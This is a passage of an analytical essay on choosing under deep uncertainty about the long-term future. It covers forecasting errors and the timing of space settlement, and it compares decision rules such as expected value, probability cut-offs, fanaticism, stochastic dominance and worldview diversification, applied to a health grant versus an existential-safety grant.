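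The way a question is asked can shift the answer by more than the width of such an interval. When the researchers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds (one in so many) instead of a percentage, the answers fell by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team, and expected it to be smaller among people used to probabilities. But even an effect of one order of magnitude would reduce a credence of 0.5 per cent in the long future to 0.05 per cent, which is enough to switch the fund from its safety programme to vaccines.

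Averaging more forecasts does not remove an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose each forecaster's error has a random part with a standard deviation of 3 and a shared part with a standard deviation of 1, because they all use the same model. The typical error is about 3.2 for one forecaster, 1.04 for the average of a hundred, and 1 for the average of a million. In the 25-year study, averaging helped most at the longest range, which suggests that much of the disagreement at that range was random. But averaging could not have helped cosmologists who assumed before 1998 that the expansion of the universe was slowing down, or readers of a safety report with a flaw that none of them had noticed.

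Estimates of different dangers may also share an error. Tournament participants who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. If one general outlook shapes all three estimates, a list of separate risks reflects less independent judgement than it appears to.

Two people can reach the same probability through different models, so recording only the number can hide a rival model that deserves attention. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007 at 18 per cent. One thinks the regime has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving, but a 90 per cent chance of building a bomb if it does. The other puts these chances at 90 and 20 per cent respectively. If the regime survives, the first should raise the forecast to 90 per cent and the second to only 20. Someone who had kept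 only the 18 per cent would not know to watch whether the regime survived.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people with rival views design tests together. Each side would choose questions that it expected the other to get wrong, and would say beforehand how much each possible result should change its view. Otherwise, sceptics could dismiss a success as luck, and optimists could blame a failure on rushed or badly chosen forecasters. Few questions that divide rival models of the far future will be answered soon, but each model's supporters could at least say which observations would count against it.

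### Settling space before the question is closed

A mistaken model does the most damage when people act on it in a way that nobody can undo. A settlement on Mars might be a mistake, but a message from Earth would arrive in under half an hour and people could still bring the settlers home. A mistaken decision to settle another star would be much harder to reverse. Suppose a ship leaves at half the speed of light, and after a thousand years the people at home realise that sending it was a terrible error. The ship is then 500 light years away, and a radio warning will take another thousand years to reach it. If the ship travels at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning will take 99,000 years. The settlers may not want to listen, and by then they may have sent out ships of their own.

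Astronomy provides little reason to hurry. On Ord's figures, a delay of 400 years would lose us less than one ten-millionth of the galaxies we could reach. Competition makes the loss larger. Suppose rival civilisations in every direction are expanding towards us as fast as we could expand, and we would meet them in 200 million years, the early end of Hanson and colleagues' range. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, if we start *d* years late, each meeting point moves towards us by the distance a ship covers in *d*/2 years. A delay of a million years would then lose us about 0.75 per cent of the volume we would otherwise occupy, and a delay of 400 years about three parts in a million.

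The better argument for haste is that we might not survive the wait. Suppose that settling space would end the danger of extinction, and that someone gives a 60 per cent chance to a good future among the stars and 40 per cent to an equally bad one. If a good future is worth 1 and a bad one –1, leaving now is worth 0.6 – 0.4, or 0.2. If people wait until they know which future they would get, and leave only if it is good, the plan is worth 0.6 times their chance of surviving until then. Waiting is better as long as that chance is above one in three. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, waiting four centuries is still better than leaving now. If the risk is 1 per cent, waiting is better for up to about 11,000 years.

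Both assumptions in this example are generous. Waiting might reveal only half of the bad futures, and then a wait at the higher risk would be justified for three centuries at most. Early settlements also might not end the danger, if Thorstad is right that nearby colonies would help little. If settlement offers little protection for the first thousand years, most of the argument for leaving at once disappears.

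Ord recommends in *The Precipice* that humanity first make itself safe and then take time to think about what kind of future it wants. That plan requires everyone to wait. If twenty groups could each launch a ship, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of deciding to do so, the chance of at least one launch would be 64 per cent. A careful group might conclude that it should leave before a reckless one does, but a reckless group that thought itself careful would reach the same conclusion.

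## Rules for deciding when models disagree, applied to one choice

People with the same evidence about settling space could still disagree about whether to launch a ship, because they follow different rules for choosing under uncertainty. Such rules are easiest to compare when applied to the same choice. The organisation in Tarsney's example can spend $1 million on either a health grant, which is certain to do one unit of good (about 333 lives saved), or a safety grant, whose value depends on which model of the future is right.

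| Model | Credence | Health grant | Safety grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation stays on Earth | 0.9 | 1 | 0.000012 |
| It expands and is moderately stable | 0.0999 | 1 | 33,200 |
| It expands and is highly stable | 0.0001 | 1 | 47.4 million |

The values are Tarsney's results for one nullifying event every 1,000 years on Earth, and every 100,000 or 1 million years with expansion. The credences are invented. Every value for the safety grant already accounts for the grant's small effect, a 2 × 10^-14 increase in the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years.

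### Averaging the models

Weighting each value by its credence gives

0.9 × 0.000012 + 0.0999 × 33,200 + 0.0001 × 47,400,000 ≈ 8,057,

so the safety grant wins easily. About 59 per cent of the total comes from highly stable expansion, to which the organisation gives a credence of only 1 in 10,000.

The orthodox advice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, is to maximise expected utility. The usual defence is a theorem that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some measure of utility. But Tarsney (2018) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that this utility can be any quantity that rises with the number of lives saved. Someone could meet all the conditions and still prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving ten lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. The theorem therefore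 doesn't require the organisation to average the lives themselves, as it does to get 8,057.

Zhao offers a different defence, which considers many decisions together. *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. This is persuasive for a charity that takes many modest gambles, since its good and bad luck will roughly cancel. It is much harder to apply to the safety grant, because it would take about 35 trillion independent grants to have an even chance that at least one of them decided whether humanity survived. Those grants would cost more than 300,000 years of the world's present economic output. They also could not be independent, because they would all affect humanity's survival over the same thousand years.

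The average is also very sensitive to small credences in bad futures. Suppose the organisation moves 0.0002 of its credence from the Earth model to one in which civilisation expands and lasts as long as in the highly stable model, but is as bad as that model's civilisation is good. The safety grant is worth –47.4 million under the new model, so the grant's average falls from 8,057 to about –1,420. A shift of 0.00017 would be enough to reverse the choice.

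### Ignoring small probabilities

Many people first think the safety grant's chance of success is too small to bother with. That could mean several things, which lead to different choices.

The organisation might drop any *model* with a credence below 1 in 1,000. This would remove highly stable expansion, but moderately stable expansion would still contribute about 3,317 units, so the organisation would choose the safety grant. However, the result depends on how finely the organisation divides its models. If it split moderately stable expansion into 1,000 versions with slightly different speeds of settlement, each would have a credence of about 1 in 10,000. It would then drop them all and choose the health grant, although its evidence had not changed. The choice of cut-off can distort the result just as much. With the bad future included, a cut-off of 1 in 7,000 would remove the highly stable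 good future but keep the bad one, and the average would be about –6,160.

The organisation might instead ignore improbable *outcomes*. Every exact history of the next million years is extremely improbable, so taking this rule literally would leave nothing to compare. A better version, which Tarsney (2023) calls tail discounting in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years under every model. Worlds in which it survives and expands then have a total probability of about 8 per cent, with or without the grant. Ignoring the best 0.1 per cent leaves most of these worlds, and the safety grant is still worth about 3,300 units if all the civilisations that survive under one model are equally valuable. The health grant would be worth more only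 if the organisation ignored the best 8 per cent of all possible futures.

Or it might ignore small chances of *making a difference*. The grant has a 2 × 10^-14 chance of deciding whether humanity survives, so under any ordinary cut-off it has no value and the health grant is the better choice. This rule seems closest to what objectors have in mind. But 500 billion such grants would together raise the probability of survival by one percentage point, and an organisation that used this rule would reject every one of them.

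Tarsney thinks that what ultimately matters is how well things turn out, so we shouldn't focus on our own contribution. Even without a given person's vote, for example, a candidate has some middling chance of winning, and that vote raises it very slightly. Reducing the risk of extinction likewise makes a small difference between two probabilities, neither of which is small. Anyone who wants to oppose the safety grant must therefore be willing to ignore small differences in probability as well as small probabilities.

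Tarsney then shows that ignoring small differences in probability can leave you certainly worse off. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states of the world, and you start with 1,001 happy years in each. Someone offers you a trade that adds one happy year in every state but takes away 1,001 in state number one. If you ignore differences in probability of 1 in 1,000, you accept, since the extra year is certain and the loss is too improbable to count. You then accept the same trade for state number two, and so on. After 1,000 trades, you have only 1,000 happy years in every state. A person with a cut-off of 10^-15 would need 10^15 trades to end up worse off. Tarsney admits that this makes the problem less severe, but he still regards preferences that run in a circle as a very serious drawback.

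The best argument for a cut-off is probably one from the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who points out that people cannot assign perfectly precise probabilities. If they may treat a probability of zero as zero, they must also be allowed to treat anything within some small margin of zero that way. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that the same tolerance would have to apply to the margin itself. Anyone who may ignore probabilities up to the margin may then ignore those up to twice the margin, then three times, and eventually all of them. This defeats the argument from imprecision, but it doesn't rule out simply agreeing on a cut-off, as people agree on a speed limit. A cut-off chosen that way is a convention, though, and gives no reason to think the safety grant is worthless.

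### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for the view that, however large a sure benefit is, a gamble with any probability of success above zero is better if its finite payoff is large enough. He admits that this seems absurd, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Such findings are a good reason to be cautious about our reactions to a probability of 10^-14, but they are not evidence that the fanatical reaction is correct.

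He also gives a positive argument, which originates with Nick Beckstead. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999 per cent seems better than saving one life for certain. Lowering the probability by another millionth of its value also seems worthwhile if the number of lives becomes vastly larger. If every such trade is an improvement, and improvements carry over from step to step, the last gamble in the series must be better than saving one life for certain. After about 32 million steps, the probability falls to that of the safety grant.

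Beckstead and Teruji Thomas turned this series into a paradox with no attractive way out. You can accept the final gamble, however small its chance of paying off, which they call recklessness. You can refuse some step in the series, which they call timidity, because you turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or you can accept every step and still reject the final gamble, but then you must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

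Wilkinson thinks timidity has worse implications than it seems to. Most people would agree that multiplying all the payoffs in a choice by the same number shouldn't reverse the preference. According to a summary of Wilkinson's paper, anyone who accepts this principle but rejects fanaticism is left with a very odd rule, on which there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even the smallest prize at the higher one. Such a rule would be useless to an organisation that can't estimate its probabilities to within a factor of ten.

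A popular form of timidity puts a ceiling on utility, so that each further life counts for less as the total number of good lives rises. Wilkinson objects that the value of saving people today would then depend on how many good lives have already been lived, so the organisation would need evidence about places such as ancient Egypt to make its choice. Tarsney adds that a ceiling can make matters worse for opponents of fanaticism. If a wonderful future is already very likely, utility is probably close to the ceiling, and saving a few hundred more people hardly raises it. Extinction would still destroy nearly all of that utility, so even a tiny reduction in the risk can be worth more than the health grant.

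These are strong arguments against the usual alternatives, but they don't establish that the organisation should choose the safety grant. Fanaticism is only the view that *some* payoff is large enough to justify accepting a tiny probability of getting it. If the safety grant decides whether humanity survives, it produces about 4 × 10^17 units on average, and Beckstead's series doesn't show that this is enough at a probability of 2 × 10^-14. The payoff in the series reaches 10 to the power of 10 billion lives by the second step, far more than in any published estimate of the future. Someone could therefore accept every step, and so become a fanatic, and still choose the health grant.

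### When the rest of the universe is uncertain

Tarsney himself suggests that a choice is irrational only if another option stochastically dominates it. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching each level of value, and a higher probability of reaching at least one. He intends this rule to keep ordinary gambles and avoid fanatical ones.

On its own, this seems much too permissive. Suppose a gamble saves two lives if a coin lands heads and loses one if it lands tails. The gamble has a better chance of saving two lives, but doing nothing has a better chance of losing none, so neither option dominates.

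The comparison changes when people care about the total value of the world and are unsure what the rest of the world contains. For any target total, the gamble gets you there if the rest of the world falls short by up to two lives and the coin lands heads. It makes you miss the target if the rest of the world exceeds it by less than one life and the coin lands tails. When all nearby totals are about equally probable, the first range is roughly twice as probable as the second because it is twice as wide. The gamble therefore improves your chance of reaching *every* target, so it dominates.

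Even modest uncertainty about the rest of the world brings this rule very close to averaging in everyday cases. If you are 95 per cent sure that the total lies within a range of 1,000 lives, and the gamble has a 50 per cent chance of losing a life, averaging requires a chance of saving two above 25 per cent, and dominance requires 25.2 per cent. But if the gamble could save 2,000 lives, averaging requires a chance of only 0.025 per cent, whereas dominance requires 0.3 per cent, twelve times as much.

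For very large prizes, Tarsney calculates that the lowest probability at which a gamble can dominate is roughly the sure benefit divided by the width of the middle half of your uncertainty about the rest of the world. The safety grant has about a 2 × 10^-15 chance of both saving humanity and leading to expansion. For it to dominate a sure benefit of 1, that width must be at least about 5 × 10^14 units, or about 1.7 × 10^17 lives. If the uncertainty is narrower, the organisation may choose either grant.

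Such wide uncertainty is quite plausible, because the universe is much larger than the part we can observe, with no known upper limit on its size, and nobody knows how many other civilisations it contains or whether life in them is good. Tarsney concludes that the uncertainty is probably wide enough to require work on existential risk in choices like this one, though he says the conclusion is not particularly robust and calls such cases borderline.

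Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to have no ranking at all when neither option dominates, and would use dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. Tarsney's rule would permit a person who was certain about the rest of the world to save one life for sure rather than take a 99 per cent chance of saving a billion. Tarsney can reply that nobody is in that position, but his rule then has a stranger result. An organisation that became convinced that the rest of the universe was empty would become permitted to choose the health grant, although neither grant affects the rest of the universe, much as some theories make a choice today depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

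Tarsney's rule also conflicts with what the organisation would do if it learned more. Suppose an oracle were about to reveal exactly how much value the rest of the universe contains. Whatever the amount, the organisation could choose the health grant once the uncertainty was gone, but until then the rule says it must choose the safety grant. Wilkinson argues that one of the severe problems of avoiding fanaticism is that we fail to rank options as we already know we would after learning more. Tarsney's rule still has the best defence of any rule here, because it is very hard to justify choosing an option that, for every level of value, has a lower chance of reaching that level.

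### Shrinking large estimates

So far the organisation has taken 8,057 at face value. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued against doing this with an estimate that rests on so much guesswork. Most ways of spending money do a moderate amount of good, so when a rough calculation makes one look thousands of times better than the rest, a mistake in the calculation is often the more likely explanation.

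In his model, you begin with a prior, a distribution of credence over how good such a project is before anyone has made an estimate. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of *X* then arrives, with a standard error of *E*. By Bayes' theorem, the new best guess is

*X*/(1 + *E*²).

If the error stays at 1, the guess is always half the estimate, so a larger estimate still raises the guess. But Karnofsky points out that the largest estimates also tend to be the roughest. If the error is as large as the estimate, the guess becomes *X*/(1 + *X*²), so once the estimate passes 1, raising it further weakens the case for funding the project. The guess is 0.5 for an estimate of 1 and about 0.1 for an estimate of 10. For 8,057 it is 0.00012, so the health grant is the better choice.

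That result depends on the bell curve as well as on the error. Under a standard normal prior, the probability that a project is worth more than 40 units is about 10^-350. Almost no evidence could overcome a credence that low, which resembles the 10^-1000 that Tarsney's reviewer suggested for densely populated stars. The good that different projects do varies enormously, so a prior with heavier tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, is more realistic. Under a Cauchy prior, the probability of exceeding a large value falls only tenfold when the value rises tenfold.

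Under a Cauchy prior with half its probability between –1 and 1, if the error is as large as the estimate, the best guess levels off at about 0.95 as the estimate grows, instead of falling towards zero. The two grants are then almost equally good. If the error is only a tenth of the estimate, the best guess for the safety grant is about 7,900 under the Cauchy prior and 0.012 under the normal one. The choice therefore depends on the shape of the prior far from the centre, where there are hardly any past projects to learn from.

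Karnofsky's rule also risks counting the same doubt twice. The 8,057 is already an average that includes a 90 per cent credence that the safety grant is practically worthless. If that credence reflects all the organisation's doubts, the estimate needs no further correction. Shrinkage is most useful when an organisation has compared many projects and picked the one with the highest estimate, because the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

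### Using a range of credences

The organisation may think that nothing justifies a credence of 0.0999 in moderately stable expansion. If it uses every credence from 10^-6 to 0.1 instead, that model's contribution ranges from 0.03 units to 3,320. The safety grant is worse than the health grant at the lowest credence and thousands of times better at the highest. Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen uses, neither grant is better than the other.

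The choice is undecided only if the credence in highly stable expansion is also open to doubt. At a credence of 1 in 10,000, that model contributes 4,740 units, which is enough to decide the choice by itself. For the choice to stay undecided, the organisation would also have to allow credences in the model below about one in 50 million. People who find 0.0999 falsely precise may feel the same about 1 in 10,000, but they need a reason to include values that low, because otherwise the indecision comes from the range they chose rather than from their uncertainty about the model.

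The best defence of using a range is that it doesn't require anyone to claim knowledge they lack. Its worst result comes from a series of choices. Suppose the organisation has chosen the health grant and is then offered the safety grant in exchange. Neither is better, so it may agree. It is then offered half the health grant in exchange for the safety grant. Half the health grant is worth 0.5, which also lies between 0.03 and 3,320, so it may agree again. It has followed the rule both times and lost half the money it started with.

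Tarsney, who favours incomplete preferences as a response to fanaticism, describes a policy that prevents the sure loss. Each time you choose one option over another, you treat that choice as a preference and keep to it and everything that follows from it. The organisation gave up the health grant for the safety grant, so it must rank the safety grant at least as high, and therefore above half a health grant. In the series of 1,000 trades, the policy lets you accept 999 and makes you refuse the last. But the first choice is still arbitrary, so two organisations with the same evidence could commit themselves to opposite policies for ever.

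### Looking for an option that does well enough

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, then working with the RAND Corporation, proposed another approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They thought arguing about probabilities a century ahead was unproductive, and suggested using computers to test policies against thousands of different futures. A policy's regret in each future is how much worse it does than the best available policy. Analysts look for a policy with low regret across most futures, search for the futures in which it fails, then redesign and retest it. The resulting policies are often adaptive, with targets that change if circumstances do.

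In the original table, the safety grant's greatest regret is about 1 unit, which occurs if civilisation stays on Earth. The health grant's is 47,399,999 units, which occurs if civilisation expands and is highly stable, so the safety grant is clearly more robust on this comparison. If the organisation adds the bad future, the safety grant's greatest regret rises to 47,400,001 units, 2 more than the health grant's, and the health grant ranks first. Lempert and colleagues don't recommend choosing by the single greatest regret, and this reversal shows why. But any count of the futures in which a policy does well also depends on which futures the analysts include.

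In *Tough Enough?* (2022), Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine a related rule called robust satisficing. It recommends an option whose results are good enough under as wide a range of plausible models as possible, even if another option has a higher average. They argue that this may be a rule of rational choice, rather than a shortcut, when people can't assign sensible probabilities. Someone planning for a century of unknown conditions has good reason to want a plan that won't fail badly, and can follow the rule without assigning any probabilities.

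The choice depends on what counts as good enough. If the standard is 1 unit, the health grant meets it under every model, while the safety grant fails under the model with 90 per cent of the credence. If the standard is 10 units, the health grant fails under every model and the safety grant passes under both models with expansion. The table gives no reason to prefer either standard. With a standard of 1, the organisation would still choose the health grant if the safety grant were worth 0.99 units under the Earth-only model and a trillion under the others, which is hard to defend.

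These methods work best when it is still possible to add a new option. Suppose a disease-monitoring programme would save 80 per cent as many people now as the health grant, and reduce the risk of extinction half as much as the safety grant. It would be worth 0.8 units if civilisation stayed on Earth and about 16,600 with moderately stable expansion. Few people would object to it in either scenario. But no programme that helps humanity survive can do well in a future where survival is a disaster, so a new option can't remove the disagreement about such futures.

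### Dividing the money

An organisation could also split its money instead of choosing. In 2016 Karnofsky described how Open Philanthropy, which he then led, practised "worldview diversification". A worldview here is a set of values and beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping people alive today or protecting future generations. The donor sets aside a substantial budget for each worldview it finds plausible, rather than giving everything to the one with the highest expected value.

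If the organisation splits its million dollars in proportion to its credences, $900,000 goes to health and $100,000 to safety. If results are proportional to spending, the average value is 0.9 + 805.7, or about 807 units, compared with 8,057 if it spent everything on safety. Someone who trusts the average will think splitting the money wastes nine-tenths of the value it could have produced.

The first dollars spent on a cause usually do the most good, which often justifies splitting money among causes of similar value. The difference here is too large for that, because health would become the better use only once the last dollar spent on safety did less than an eight-thousandth as much good as the average figure implies. A stronger reason to split the money is that the average may be wrong in ways no one has noticed. People who are unsure which worldview is best could also see a split as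 a fair agreement that they would have accepted before learning which worldview would dominate the calculation. A donor that supports several causes also learns about all of them, so it can change course more easily.

The size of each budget depends on how the donor counts worldviews. If it split concern for people alive today into separate worldviews about health and poverty, and gave every worldview an equal share, safety's share would fall from a half to a third. Dividing the money can also fund projects that work against each other. Someone who believes that survival would be a disaster could claim a small budget and use it to obstruct the safety grant. The two sides would do better to agree on another goal, such as making the future less cruel if humanity survives, but they would have to bargain to reach that agreement.

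Splitting the money also offers little protection against the bad future. If that future gets a credence of 0.0002, spending $100,000 on safety has an average value of about –142 units, and the $900,000 spent on health adds only 0.9. A mix of investments protects an ordinary saver because no single loss is hundreds of times larger than everything else combined.

### How the verdicts compare

| Rule | Original table | With 0.0002 on the bad future |
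|---|---|---|
| Average the models | Safety | Health |
| Drop models below 1 in 1,000 | Safety | Safety |
| Cut off the best and worst 0.1 per cent of outcomes | Safety | Safety |
| Ignore chances below one in a billion of making a difference | Health | Health |
| Avoid dominated options | Safety if uncertainty about the rest of the universe is wide enough, otherwise either | Either, or health if that uncertainty is vastly wider |
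| Shrink with a normal prior and an error as large as the estimate | Health | Health |
| Shrink with a Cauchy prior and an error a tenth of the estimate | Safety | Health |
| Use wide ranges of credence | Either | Either |
| Minimise the greatest regret | Safety | Health, by 2 units |
| Require at least 1 unit under every model | Health | Health |
| Divide by credence | 90 per cent health, 10 per cent safety | Much the same |

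Averaging seems the best starting point, because it uses all the credences and most of the other rules give worse results in some cases. But if moving 0.0002 of credence changes the choice, the organisation should not be confident in it, and should prefer research or a better option if it can find one. Dropping models with little credence makes this sensitivity harder to see but doesn't remove it. Only the two rules that ignore improbable models or outcomes firmly favour the safety grant in both columns, and they do so by leaving out the bad future.

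Much of the disagreement in the middle column arises because the safety grant barely changes the probability of survival. If $1 million reduced the risk by 10^-7, as Todd's estimate implies, the safety grant would be worth 60 units even if civilisation stayed on Earth. It would then have the higher average whatever credences the organisation gave the three original models, with no regret and a satisfactory result under all of them. The normal prior would still favour the health grant if the error grew with the estimate, and so would a rule that ignored chances below one in a million. But the larger effect would also multiply the harm. With a credence of 0.0002 in the bad future, the average would fall from –1,420 units to about –7 billion.
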